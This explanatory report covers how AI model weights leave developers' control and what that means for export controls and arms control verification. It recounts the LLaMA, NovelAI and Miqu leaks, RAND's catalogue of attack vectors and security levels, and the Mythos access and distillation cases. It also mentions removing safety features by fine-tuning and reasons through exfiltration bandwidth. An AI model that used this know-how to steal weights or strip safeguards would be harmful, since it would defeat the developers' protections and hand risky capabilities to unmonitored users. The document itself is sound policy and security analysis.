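# Leaked and open AI model weights: what copying does to export controls and arms control

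## What are model weights, and how do they differ from goods that can be counted?

The weights of an AI model, or its parameters, are the numbers that are set during training and determine what the model does. They are stored in an ordinary computer file. Anyone who has the file can copy it, and anyone who also has suitable hardware can run the model. Since 2023 the weights of many models have spread beyond their developers, some because the developer published them and some because a recipient or an intruder passed them on. Governments that want to limit who uses advanced AI can draw on two older instruments, export controls and arms control agreements. Both developed mostly around physical objects such as machine tools, missiles and nuclear material. How well they work on a file depends on a few properties of weights.

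### What training produces

To run a language model, software breaks the input text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns them into numbers. It passes these through dozens of layers, multiplying them by the weights and adding up the results, to predict the next token. It then appends that token to the text and repeats the process. Running a finished model in this way is called inference, and it does not change the weights.

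Training sets a model's weights. The developer shows the model examples, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. NTIA, the US Commerce Department agency that reported on open models under a 2023 executive order, describes weights as the numerical values a model has learned. RAND, a research organisation that studied how to protect weights from theft, uses the term for all the learnable parameters that training on massive datasets produces. The weights are the expensive part, but a user also needs code that matches the model's architecture, the plan by which its layers connect.

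Meta's LLaMA models of early 2023 show how much computation training takes. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports that the largest model had 65.2 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its final training run used 2,048 of Nvidia's A100 chips for about 21 days, or 1,022,362 chip-hours. The team estimated that developing the whole family occupied the same number of chips for about five months. Generating a thousand-token answer involves processing less than a billionth as much text as that final run, and doesn't require adjusting the weights.

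Later models cost far more to train. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, one of RAND's authors, cites an estimate of $78 million for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Anyone who obtains the file gets the product of that spending. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes RAND's judgement that in some cases, though not all, a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it.

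The AI industry as a whole uses more computing power for inference, or running trained models, than for training them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites estimates from Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business that inference makes up 80 to 90 percent of the workload. Those figures cover all customers combined, however, and the same paper estimates that a single copy of a large model needs perhaps a few dozen chips. Training is paid for once, up front, and each user then pays only for their own use.

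### How large the file is

The size of the file follows from the number of parameters and the precision with which the developer stores each one:

$$\text{size in bytes} = \text{parameters} \times \text{bytes per parameter}$$

Developers typically distribute weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, each, so the 65.2 billion weights of LLaMA-65B take up about 130 GB. At 4 bits each, they take up about 33 GB. A model with two trillion weights at 8 bits each takes up 2 TB.

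Measured figures agree with the formula. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-405B, a later Meta model with 405 billion parameters, needs about 810 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter. *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models* (2026) gives about 1.5 TB for GLM-5.1, which has 754 billion parameters. Running a model takes some additional memory, mainly to store intermediate results about the text so far.

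These files are large for a household but small for a data centre. At one gigabit per second, transferring 130 GB takes about 17 minutes, and 2 TB takes about four and a half hours. Either amount fits on a pocket-sized drive.

Going from 16 bits to 4 is an example of quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. This rounds the weights, so the model loses some quality. *RAMP* (2026) describes the loss at 4 to 8 bits as modest but uneven, because rounding the final layer, which turns the result back into text, reduces quality more than rounding many of the middle layers.

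Small files also reduce the hardware needed to change a model. A pretrained model has finished its costly main training, and others can adapt it by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on new examples. The result is a derivative model, a term that also covers models made by merging or compressing existing weights. *ModuLoRA* (2023) compared the memory needed to fine-tune LLaMA-65B by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. This took 360 GB at full precision, 37 GB at 4 bits, and 22 GB at 2 bits, which fits on one consumer graphics card. The test used short texts, one at a time, so heavier jobs would need more. Recipients can also use fine-tuning to remove safeguards that a developer built into the weights. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* recounts that researchers with $200 and a single chip trained the safety features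 out of Llama 2 Chat, another Meta model with public weights.

### Rivalry and excludability

Economists sort goods by whether they are rivalrous and whether they are excludable, and the definitions in Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) fit model weights well. A good is rivalrous if one party's use of it precludes use by another, and nonrivalrous if one party's use in no way limits another's. It is excludable if its owner can prevent others from using it. Rivalry depends only on technology, while excludability depends on both technology and law. For example, a computer program's code can be made excludable by a legal ban on copying, or by encryption and copy protection.

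Romer contrasts the ability to add with a design for a new product. Teaching a second person to add costs as much as teaching the first, whereas copying a design on a disk drive costs very little compared with creating it. Model weights behave like the design, so the word "training" is a little misleading, since it suggests teaching a person.

Closed weights are nonrivalrous but excludable. The developer keeps the file on its own servers and lets customers send inputs and receive outputs through a web page or a programming interface. Millions of people can use the model at once without having the weights, and the developer can refuse access to any of them. Open weights are those the developer has published for anyone to download. Leaked weights circulate without the developer's permission, either because an authorised recipient passed them on, as happened with LLaMA in 2023, or because somebody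 stole them. Between closed and open, a developer can give the file only to vetted researchers or publish it under a licence that restricts its use, though NTIA observes that such licences can be hard to enforce.

Weights remain nonrivalrous after they are published or leaked, but they lose most of their excludability. NTIA points out that a developer that publishes weights cannot later rescind access or moderate what people do with the model. A site that hosts the file can remove it, but people who have already downloaded it can share it by other means. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model without a hosting site, using BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users pass pieces of a file to one another and no single party is in charge.

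After a leak, the developer keeps its legal rights, so it has lost only the technological half of what Romer calls excludability. The legal half is weak, however. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* lists the tools that societies use against unsanctioned copying (intellectual property, contracts and criminal law) and finds them far from perfectly effective, especially across borders. A court can order a company in its jurisdiction to stop using a leaked file, but it can do much less about an unidentified person abroad.

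### What export controls and verification do

An export control forbids sending certain items abroad without a government licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination country, the end user and the purpose. The rules can also cover later transfers, either from one foreign country to another (a re-export) or between users within one foreign country (an in-country transfer). Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a deemed export. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the US order of 2026 on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, required a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer to any foreign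 person worldwide. Such a rule depends on the lawful holder, who has to know that a transfer is about to happen and be able to refuse it.

Arms control lacks a licensing authority. States agree to limit their own weapons, and, as *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) explains, no outside party can force them to comply, so they rely mainly on reciprocity. Verification helps each state find out whether the others are keeping their word. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this. A state declares its nuclear facilities and the material in them, and operators keep accounts of stocks and flows. Inspectors visit to count, weigh and sample the material. They put stored material under seals or cameras so that they don't have to measure it again if nobody has touched it. Even a false declaration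 helps, because a detailed lie is easier to expose than a vague one. The system has failed mainly at sites that states did not declare. Iraq nearly built a weapon through secret facilities in the early 1990s, and governments then negotiated wider powers for the inspectors.

### Uranium, chips and weights compared

Highly enriched uranium, which has a high concentration of the isotope a bomb needs, suits such a system about as well as any material could. Baker notes that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are relatively rare and emit radiation, and that acquiring them is the hardest step in making a weapon. The specialised chips that train and run AI models share some of these advantages.

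| | Highly enriched uranium | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a holder copy it? | No. More uranium takes more enrichment | No. More chips take an advanced factory | Yes, in minutes or hours |
| Does it give off a signal? | Yes, radiation | A single chip does not. A large data centre shows in its size and power use | No |
| Can an inspector count it? | Yes, by weighing and measuring | Yes, piece by piece | No. A holder can make or hide copies at will |
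| Can an authority take it back? | Yes | Yes | One copy at a time, without proof that it was the last |
| What does its use require? | For a weapon, a design, assembly and a means of delivery | Electricity, cooling and software | Suitable chips and software |

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* rates the same properties on a coarser scale. It rates computing power high on detectability, excludability and quantifiability, and trained models low on detectability and quantifiability but medium on excludability. The medium rating seems a fair average for closed and open weights, though it doesn't describe either very well.

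The same work likens AI training to uranium enrichment because both are long, costly industrial processes that turn a tractable input into something powerful, but it concedes that the release of weights has no obvious nuclear parallel. Information about bomb design can also be copied freely, but it has often not been enough to produce a bomb, because the builder still needs the material. Weights correspond to the enriched uranium in this comparison but can be copied like a bomb design, so publishing them lets someone with moderate expertise bypass the costly process altogether.

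The method used to account for nuclear material would not detect the copying of model weights. An inspector takes the opening stock, adds receipts, subtracts shipments and compares the result with what is in the store; a shortfall is a warning. Copying a file of weights creates no shortfall, because the original stays in the store however many copies an employee makes.

When model weights are stolen, therefore, nothing goes missing. The developer's model keeps working, and the developer learns of the theft, if at all, from records of who read the file and what left the network, or because the model turns up somewhere else.

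No one can take back weights once someone else has a copy. The standard IAEA agreement lets the agency call for the return of materials it has made available to a state. A recipient of weights could return the drive as asked and still keep a copy on another. A promise to delete the file has the same problem, because an inspector who watches one copy being deleted can't tell whether others exist.

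Weights also differ from countable goods in how long it takes to make more of them. Nuclear inspectors pay close attention to enrichment capacity because it sets the "breakout time", the shortest time in which a state could produce enough material for one weapon. The first copy of a model's weights takes a long time to produce, but each later copy takes only as long as the transfer, and every recipient can become a supplier.

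None of this gets a model running without hardware, which is where scarcity returns. Romer's algebra makes the point compactly. If $A$ stands for the nonrivalrous input, here the weights, and $X$ for the rivalrous ones, here chips and electricity, then

$$F(A, \lambda X) = \lambda F(A, X).$$

Doubling the number of chips doubles the output from the same weights without a second training run, but extra copies of the weights on the same chips add nothing, because a chip busy with one party's work is not available for another's. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights of the two-trillion-parameter model would fill 25 chips of 80 GB each, leaving no room for working memory. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) accordingly treats the use of AI to automate forbidden research as a danger that, under most plausible rules, requires both the weights of a capable model and unmonitored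 chips. Quantization lowers the hardware requirement somewhat, and free software such as llama.cpp can keep part of a model in a computer's ordinary memory when the specialised chips run out of room.

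## How did LLaMA leak, and what happened to the copies?

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, and a week later anyone with a file-sharing program could download it. Better free models replaced it within months, and hardly anyone has a reason to run it today. The leak is still one of the best documented for any model's weights, because several people who handled the copies wrote down what they did and when.

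### From approved researchers to 4chan

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) offered the model in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, under a noncommercial research licence. Meta invited applications from universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories, and decided on them case by case. According to the instructions that Touvron and colleagues published with their code, approved applicants received an email containing a download link with a built-in access code. Once they had downloaded the files, only the licence restricted them from sharing the files publicly.

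On Friday 3 March, a user of the anonymous message board 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to download the models. (Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023) puts the first post on Thursday and lists only the smallest and largest models.) Someone then proposed adding the link to Meta's own LLaMA page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, as CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports. The proposal was a pull request, which anyone can submit and everyone can read, so the link was visible in Meta's repository whether or not Meta accepted the change.

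A researcher named Matthew Di Ferrante compared the leaked files with the official release and found them identical, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. The four models totaled 235 GB.

### What is known about the source

The best evidence comes from Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who redistributed the files and published the transcript of an interview about it under his user name, shawwn. He started downloading the torrent, found that it would take more than 16 hours, and looked through the files that had already arrived. One contained a working download link to Meta's servers. Presser concluded that Meta had sent this link to the leaker, who included it in the torrent by mistake.

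That suggests that an approved applicant leaked the weights, as Presser also thought. He expected Meta could identify the person by checking the link against those it had sent out. Presser was drawing inferences from outside the company, but the link does make a break-in at Meta unlikely.

Two other claims about the source seem to have been guesswork. Presser's interviewer, from The Verge, asked him about speculation that a Meta employee was sharing the model. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* reported a claim that the files held an identifier for tracing leakers, which may have grown out of the personal download link. Meta didn't deny the leak when Vice asked about it for *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. It said that some people had tried to get around its approval process and that it stood by its way of releasing models.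 It doesn't appear to have named a leaker since.

### The takedowns

Presser publicized the link, and Meta disabled it within two hours, at about two in the morning. Ninety minutes later, he had copied all the files to a Cloudflare storage service that doesn't charge the usual download fees. A script on his GitHub page, shawwn, could fetch all four models in 98 minutes. He assumed that thousands of people had used it, but he had no count.

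Meta also sent takedown requests to sites that hosted the files or pointed to them. It asked Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, to remove a LLaMA page. Hugging Face staff member osanseviero posted the request publicly in *Legal issue(s)* and invited both Meta and the page's owner to reply there. On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice against Presser's repository. The notice alleged that most of the copies other users had made of the repository also infringed, so GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories.

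Presser had put only a script on GitHub, which fetched the weights from elsewhere. The torrent had no host that Meta could send a notice to. *LLaMA-7B-HF*, posted on Hugging Face by an account called Neko-Institute-of-Science, offered a new torrent of all the model sizes dated 4 April, two weeks after the GitHub notice.

Meta's legal position was also open to dispute. Critics argued that nobody can hold copyright in numbers that an algorithm derives from other people's text. Presser thought pursuing people who were only trying out the model would hurt the company's reputation more than it would help the company.

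### Getting the model to run

Hardware looked like the main obstacle at first. Stella Biderman, who directed the research group EleutherAI, pointed out that most people didn't own the equipment to run the largest model. Touvron and colleagues had expected the 13-billion-parameter model to run on a single data-centre chip, but household computers don't have such chips.

Within days people found ways around this. One early user rented a single A100 chip for $1.50 an hour and ran the largest model on it at 8 bits per weight. By 9 March, *Meta's LLaMA 4-bit chatbot guide for language model hackers and engineer* (cedrickchee, 2023) covered 4-bit copies for graphics cards with as little as 6 GB of memory, enough for the smallest model. The programmer Simon Willison got the 13-billion-parameter model working on a MacBook Pro, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

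Much of the work on laptops used llama.cpp, a free program that the developer Georgi Gerganov wrote in March 2023 to run LLaMA on ordinary processors. The program contained no weights, and in April Justine (2023), one of its contributors, told new users to request access from Meta. But it ran leaked copies as well as authorised ones, and because it was independent code under an open licence, a takedown notice about Meta's files gave no grounds for removing it.

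The early copies also performed worse than they should have, and people who tried them complained on Twitter about the poor output. Presser traced the problem to Meta's sample code, whose default settings for choosing each next word let the model repeat itself endlessly. After changing a few of those settings, he judged LLaMA close to GPT-3, the OpenAI model that was then the usual benchmark, and he published the corrected code. The weights alone weren't quite enough to get good output, but one experienced person supplied the missing know-how in a few days.

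### Alpaca, Vicuna and the question of whose copy

LLaMA could only continue a text. In his interview of 6 March, Presser predicted that somebody would turn it into something like ChatGPT within two years at most. A week later, Stanford researchers announced Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions.

The Stanford team started with 175 human-written instructions, each with an answer, and used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 model to generate about 52,000 more in the same style. They then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on the results. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and it let Stanford skip the long process of collecting human ratings that OpenAI had used for ChatGPT. The team reported spending less than $500 on the OpenAI service and less than $100 on computing. Alpaca was a demonstration, and its makers soon took the public version offline,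 partly because it gave false answers.

Stanford seems to have worked from an authorised copy. It published its method and data but, as *Runaway LLaMA* reports, held back the trained weights while it discussed the matter with Meta. At the end of March, researchers from several universities released a chatbot called Vicuna. They published only the differences between their weights and Meta's, so users had to supply the original LLaMA weights themselves. This respected the licence, but people who had downloaded the original weights from 4chan could still use them to reconstruct Vicuna.

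Users soon passed around complete copies of Vicuna as well. On one Hugging Face page, the user edmundronald asked, *Could someone put this file in a torrent, please?* Another user suggested that the point was to keep the model available if Meta had the page removed. Others built new models on top of Vicuna. By 19 April, *LLaVA* (Willison, 2023) was describing a system that combined Vicuna, itself derived from LLaMA, with a model for reading images.

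The evidence for which of these projects used leaked copies comes almost entirely from their makers' own statements. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer who used 4chan, turned the 13-billion-parameter model into a chatbot nicknamed BasedGPT, which users prompted to produce hate speech. He said he had downloaded his copy legitimately. The leaked files were identical to the official ones, so examining BasedGPT could not have shown whether that was true. The 4-bit torrents are a clearer case, because Meta's terms did not allow anyone to distribute them publicly.

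### The senators' letter and Llama 2

On 6 June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on a Senate subcommittee on technology and law, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak. Their letter, U.S. Senate (2023), calls the spread of LLaMA regrettable and argues that Meta should have foreseen it, given how little protection the release had. It also accuses Meta of training few safeguards into the model. For example, LLaMA wrote a note posing as someone's son in need of money, which ChatGPT had refused to do.

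The senators acknowledged that open models help researchers find and fix weaknesses, and that closed ones could entrench a few large firms. They mostly questioned Meta's judgement, asking how many researchers it had approved and by what criteria, whether it had assessed the risk of a leak, what it had done to track the copies, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own servers. Hosting the model that way would have kept the weights closed, but it would have ruled out experiments that need direct access to them.

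Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat on the senators' letter, but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an "open science-based approach to AI". Later that month, VentureBeat described reports that Meta was preparing a version of LLaMA for commercial use despite the senators' questions.

That version came out on 18 July. Meta's *Llama 2* opened the new models, with up to 70 billion parameters, to individuals, researchers and "businesses of all sizes". Much as before, users had to accept a licence and wait for Meta to email them a signed link, but they no longer had to be researchers and could build commercial products on the weights. Meta had been arguing for open research before the leak and had its own commercial reasons for the release, so the leak may have done no more than show that demand existed.

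### Two other leaks: NovelAI and Miqu

Vice called LLaMA the first proprietary model of a major technology firm to leak to the public. Smaller developers' models had already leaked. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, reportedly appeared on 4chan shortly before its official release in August 2022, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*. Two months later, the image model behind Anlatan's subscription service NovelAI leaked too.

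In the NovelAI case, an intruder took the model together with the company's source code. The company was still sending takedown notices on 30 November (Anlatan, 2022). One notice named a GitHub repository with download links to the leaked software, along with 23 copies of the repository. In it, the company complained that it had caught the same user for the second time. Most of the repositories had "lowvram" in their names, meaning that someone had already adapted the software for graphics cards with little memory. Years later, NovelAI published the weights of its oldest anime model, free for research and personal use, though it didn't present them as the leaked files.

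The third leak began on about 28 January 2024, when a user called "Miqu Dev" put a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. A link appeared on 4chan the same day. People testing the model found that it did unusually well, coming second only to GPT-4 in one test. According to VentureBeat, they began to suspect that it was Mistral's because it used Mistral's prompt format and "miqu" could stand for "Mistral quantized". Some users thought Mistral had leaked it on purpose for publicity.

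None of this proved where the model came from, because anyone can copy a prompt format. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak on 31 January in a post that TechBriefly (2024) reproduces. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The file was a quantized copy of an old model that Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2, so the leaked weights descended from weights that Meta had published. Mensch said the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark of origin, but didn't say whether Mistral had used it to find the customer.

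Mistral didn't ask for the file to be removed. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page, suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. By then another user had converted the quantized file back into a full-size format, which made the model easier to adapt but couldn't restore the lost precision.

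An intruder took NovelAI's model, while Miqu and very likely LLaMA came from people the developer had trusted with a copy. This made little difference to what followed. In each case 4chan helped spread the files, volunteers repackaged them for other hardware or software within days or weeks, and no owner got them back. Meta and Anlatan could only remove individual pages from some sites. Mistral may have seen that removals would achieve little, and it had less to protect because it already had better models.

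Acting faster might not have helped much either. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published the model WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required safety test. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded it, and they put it back online.

### Did the leak do lasting harm?

The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023) quoted security researcher Jeffrey Ladish, who in the first week of March 2023 told people to expect a flood of personalised spam and phishing. That same week, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution thought Meta had ended up in the worst position, with a model still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious actor who looked for it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried less about LLaMA itself than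 about the number of powerful models in circulation, since each gave somebody another chance to discover a dangerous ability.

Presser disagreed. He recalled that people had also called GPT-2 dangerous in 2019, and that four years later hardly anyone cared about it. He expected the same to happen with LLaMA and estimated that the good would be at least ten times the bad. But he acknowledged that models might become too dangerous to share within the next ten years.

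By June the documented misuse was minor. The senators had good reason to list the worst cases, but they cited people using LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and automate the conversations, and a Stanford demonstration that made errors. BasedGPT also produced hate speech, though Ortega said his copy was authorised. The senators wrote that the full scope of possible abuse remained to be seen.

No large fraud or disinformation campaign since then has been convincingly tied to the leaked files. This is only weak evidence that the leak did little harm, because a phishing email doesn't show which model wrote it. Criminals also had alternatives, which is a better reason to doubt that the leak mattered much. The senators' letter describes people using ChatGPT, a closed model, for malware, phishing and fraud. After 18 July, anyone could get Llama 2, a stronger model than LLaMA, from Meta. Later uses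 of the Llama family, including Chinese military research, therefore can't be attributed to the leak without evidence of which files the users had.

Presser's forecast therefore looks more accurate than Ladish's for this model, though his tenfold ratio was only a guess. Clark's worry about diffusion held up better than the warnings about spam. He had written that developers were racing from maximal control towards maximal diffusion, and that Meta had a commercial incentive to join in. Four and a half months after the leak, Meta itself was distributing a better model.

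## By what other routes do models leave their developers' control?

LLaMA and Miqu leaked because people allowed to have the weights passed them on. The developers of most frontier models, the most capable of their time, now keep the weights private, but a model can still leave their control in four ways. An outsider can break in and copy the weights. An insider, such as an employee or contractor, can take them. Someone can gain unauthorised access to the model on the servers where it runs, without obtaining the weights. A competitor can distil the model by training another one on its answers.

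News reports tend to call any of these stealing a model, but the recipient ends up with quite different things.

| Route | What the recipient gets | What the developer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Theft by an outsider | The weights, and so the full model without any monitoring | Very little |
| Removal by an insider | Whatever the insider could reach, such as weights, code or hardware designs | Sue or report the insider, without being sure of recovering every copy |
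| Unauthorised access to a hosted model | Answers, for as long as the access lasts | Close the access |
| Distillation | Training data for a different model | Close the accounts, but not recover the answers |

### RAND's catalogue of attacks and its security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and five colleagues, sets out how attackers could steal weights and what it would take to stop them. The team interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government information security specialists. The report lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Many are familiar from ordinary office security, such as unpatched software, stolen passwords and bribed employees. Others involve compromised suppliers, eavesdropping on the signals that equipment gives off, or, at the extreme, a military takeover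 of the site. One category is specific to AI and includes distillation, as well as model extraction, in which an attacker tries to work out the weights themselves from a model's outputs.

The team included a vector if it found evidence of a successful real attack, or if enough of the experts vouched for it. It then scored each vector from 1 to 5 for how feasible it would be for attackers at each of five levels of ability. Eight vectors are probably infeasible for criminals and ordinary insiders but feasible for states. The scores roughly reflect the middle of expert opinion and are not measurements. The experts agreed much more about what amateurs could do than about what intelligence agencies could do.

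The five security levels (SL1 to SL5) correspond to the five kinds of attacker.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access logs, multifactor login, basic encryption |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, tracking of copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Restricted software for working with weights, at most 20 people able to copy them |
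| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely separate network, eight independent layers of defence |

Each level includes everything below it. RAND warns that strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another, so a company with excellent network security can still lose its weights to a bribed engineer or through a forgotten copy.

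In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve with existing products and expected that companies would need help from the national security community to reach it. The experts disagreed most about these upper levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

Outsiders know little about which level any developer has reached, partly because describing a company's defences in full would help attackers. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had strengthened the protection of its weights, mainly against sophisticated non-state attackers, which is roughly what SL3 covers. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a follow-up about protecting research know-how, says that the measures at the lower levels are close to industry best practice and that most frontier developers "might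 already be implementing" them. This gives no reason to think that any developer could keep out a determined state.

No theft of a frontier model's weights by an outside intruder appears to have been publicly confirmed. RAND counted at least one and arguably two irreversible leaks of leading models by 2024, LLaMA and Miqu, but neither is known to have involved an outside intruder. The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none has happened, because skilled intruders often go unnoticed for years. Many national security experts also told RAND that states' most advanced operations had almost never become public.

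### How long it takes to move the file

An intruder who has reached the weights still has to get them out, and frontier models are large. The time needed is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection. A file of 2 TB contains $16 \times 10^{12}$ bits, so at one gigabit per second

$$t = \frac{16 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{10^{9}\ \text{bits per second}} = 16{,}000\ \text{seconds} \approx 4.4\ \text{hours}.$$

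An intruder could copy the weights overnight, before anyone came to work. If the developer let only 10 GB a day leave the system that holds the weights, about a thousandth of what the line could carry, copying all 2,000 GB would take $2{,}000 / 10 = 200$ days. Security staff would have more than six months to notice, and by the end the developer might have a better model.

This is why developers limit outgoing traffic. Anthropic's May 2025 announcement included early controls of this kind. The limit is attractive because it works against many kinds of intruder, including those who got in by a route nobody had foreseen. At SL4, RAND recommends that developers build the limit into the hardware, for example with limited-bandwidth cables, because at that level it no longer trusts software to withstand an attacker.

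RAND suggests a far stricter limit than 10 GB a day, for example letting out no more than 5 percent of the size of the weights per year, so that a full copy would take 20 years. For a 2 TB model, that is 100 GB a year. At about four bytes of text per token, this allows roughly 800 tokens per second for all users together, which is far too little for a popular chatbot. The developer would have to spread its customers over many separately protected systems, each with its own copy of the weights. The experts argued heatedly about this measure, with some calling it extremely useful and compatible with normal work and others calling it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Both views seem reasonable for different systems, since an archive copy needs to send out almost no data while a copy that serves customers sends it out all day.

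Smaller files weaken the limit in direct proportion.

| File | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TB, the full model at 8 bits per weight | 4.4 hours | 200 days |
| 1 TB, the same model at 4 bits | 2.2 hours | 100 days |
| 200 GB, a tenth of the full size | 27 minutes | 20 days |
| 33 GB, LLaMA-65B at 4 bits | 4.4 minutes | 3.3 days |

The third row follows RAND's advice to assume that the "effective" size of the weights is at least ten times smaller than their size in memory, because an intruder may accept a somewhat worse copy, as users of quantized LLaMA did. RAND also doubts that a thief could do much with a very small fraction of a file, such as 1 percent. But it warns that limiting network traffic may stop working if much smaller models gain dangerous abilities. Such a limit also can't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, so SL4 bans digital devices in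 and around the storage area.

### What insiders have taken

Insiders already have access that an outside attacker would have to gain. SL2 includes no measures against them, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 adds such measures, mainly reducing how many people can access the weights and making them work through software that can't easily export a copy. Some of the experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable, since researchers need to examine the models they are improving.

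In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted an insider, former Google software engineer Linwei Ding, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to trial evidence described in San Jose Inside's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. He downloaded it to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned. By then he had founded an AI company in China and told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

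The trade secrets in the case concerned Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They did not include weights. A company with this material would know more about how to build a machine for training models, but it would still have to build the machine and train a model on it.

In August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to the order quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison, saying that the standard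 range of zero to six months did not reflect how serious the theft was, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The State Department has since imposed sanctions on Ding's business network, and he is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

A cap on outgoing data would barely have slowed Ding. As plain text, 2,000 pages come to a few megabytes, which could be sent in about a minute under a limit of 10 GB a day. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* concludes for similar reasons that know-how is harder to protect than weights. RAND notes that know-how is scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and that someone can pass on part of it in a short talk. A company can at least lock weights away, because they are a single large file.

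### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos

In April 2026 a small group gained unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected users because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model was one of two covered by the US export order of June 2026.

Bloomberg broke the story on 21 April. According to The Next Web, the group met in a private channel on Discord, a chat service, where members collected information about unreleased models. They gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, apparently by guessing its web address from the company's naming habits, and then used it regularly. They showed Bloomberg screenshots and gave a live demonstration. Fortune (2026) reports that one member worked for an outside contractor, which also helped the group gain access.

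Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's environment. It had found no evidence that the incident affected its core systems, according to Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026). These reports contain no claim that anyone took the weights. The group could send Mythos questions and read the answers, but the model stayed on servers the group didn't control.

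That makes the incident much less serious than a leak. Anthropic could cut the group off, and companies that host models normally keep records of what users ask. If the same people had obtained the file, they could have removed the model's safeguards and passed it on to anyone. Still, about two weeks passed between the announcement and Bloomberg's report, and Anthropic can't take back whatever the group learned from the model's answers in that time. The weak point was familiar, since RAND lists suppliers with access to information among its attack vectors. SL3 requires any supplier who could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the developer.

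### Distillation and the accusations of 2026

Distillation trains a new model on an existing model's answers, so it requires no break-in. Stanford's Alpaca team did it openly. Distillers pay for the answers or get them through accounts opened under false pretences. They don't copy the original weights, and the new model can have a different size and design. Developers usually forbid customers to train competing models this way, so disputes are mostly about broken terms of service and false identities.

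In February 2026 US developers accused Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. According to Just Security, Anthropic said three Chinese firms (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) had used more than 24,000 fake accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Just Security also reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions to harvest outputs systematically. Google described a smaller case, with 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

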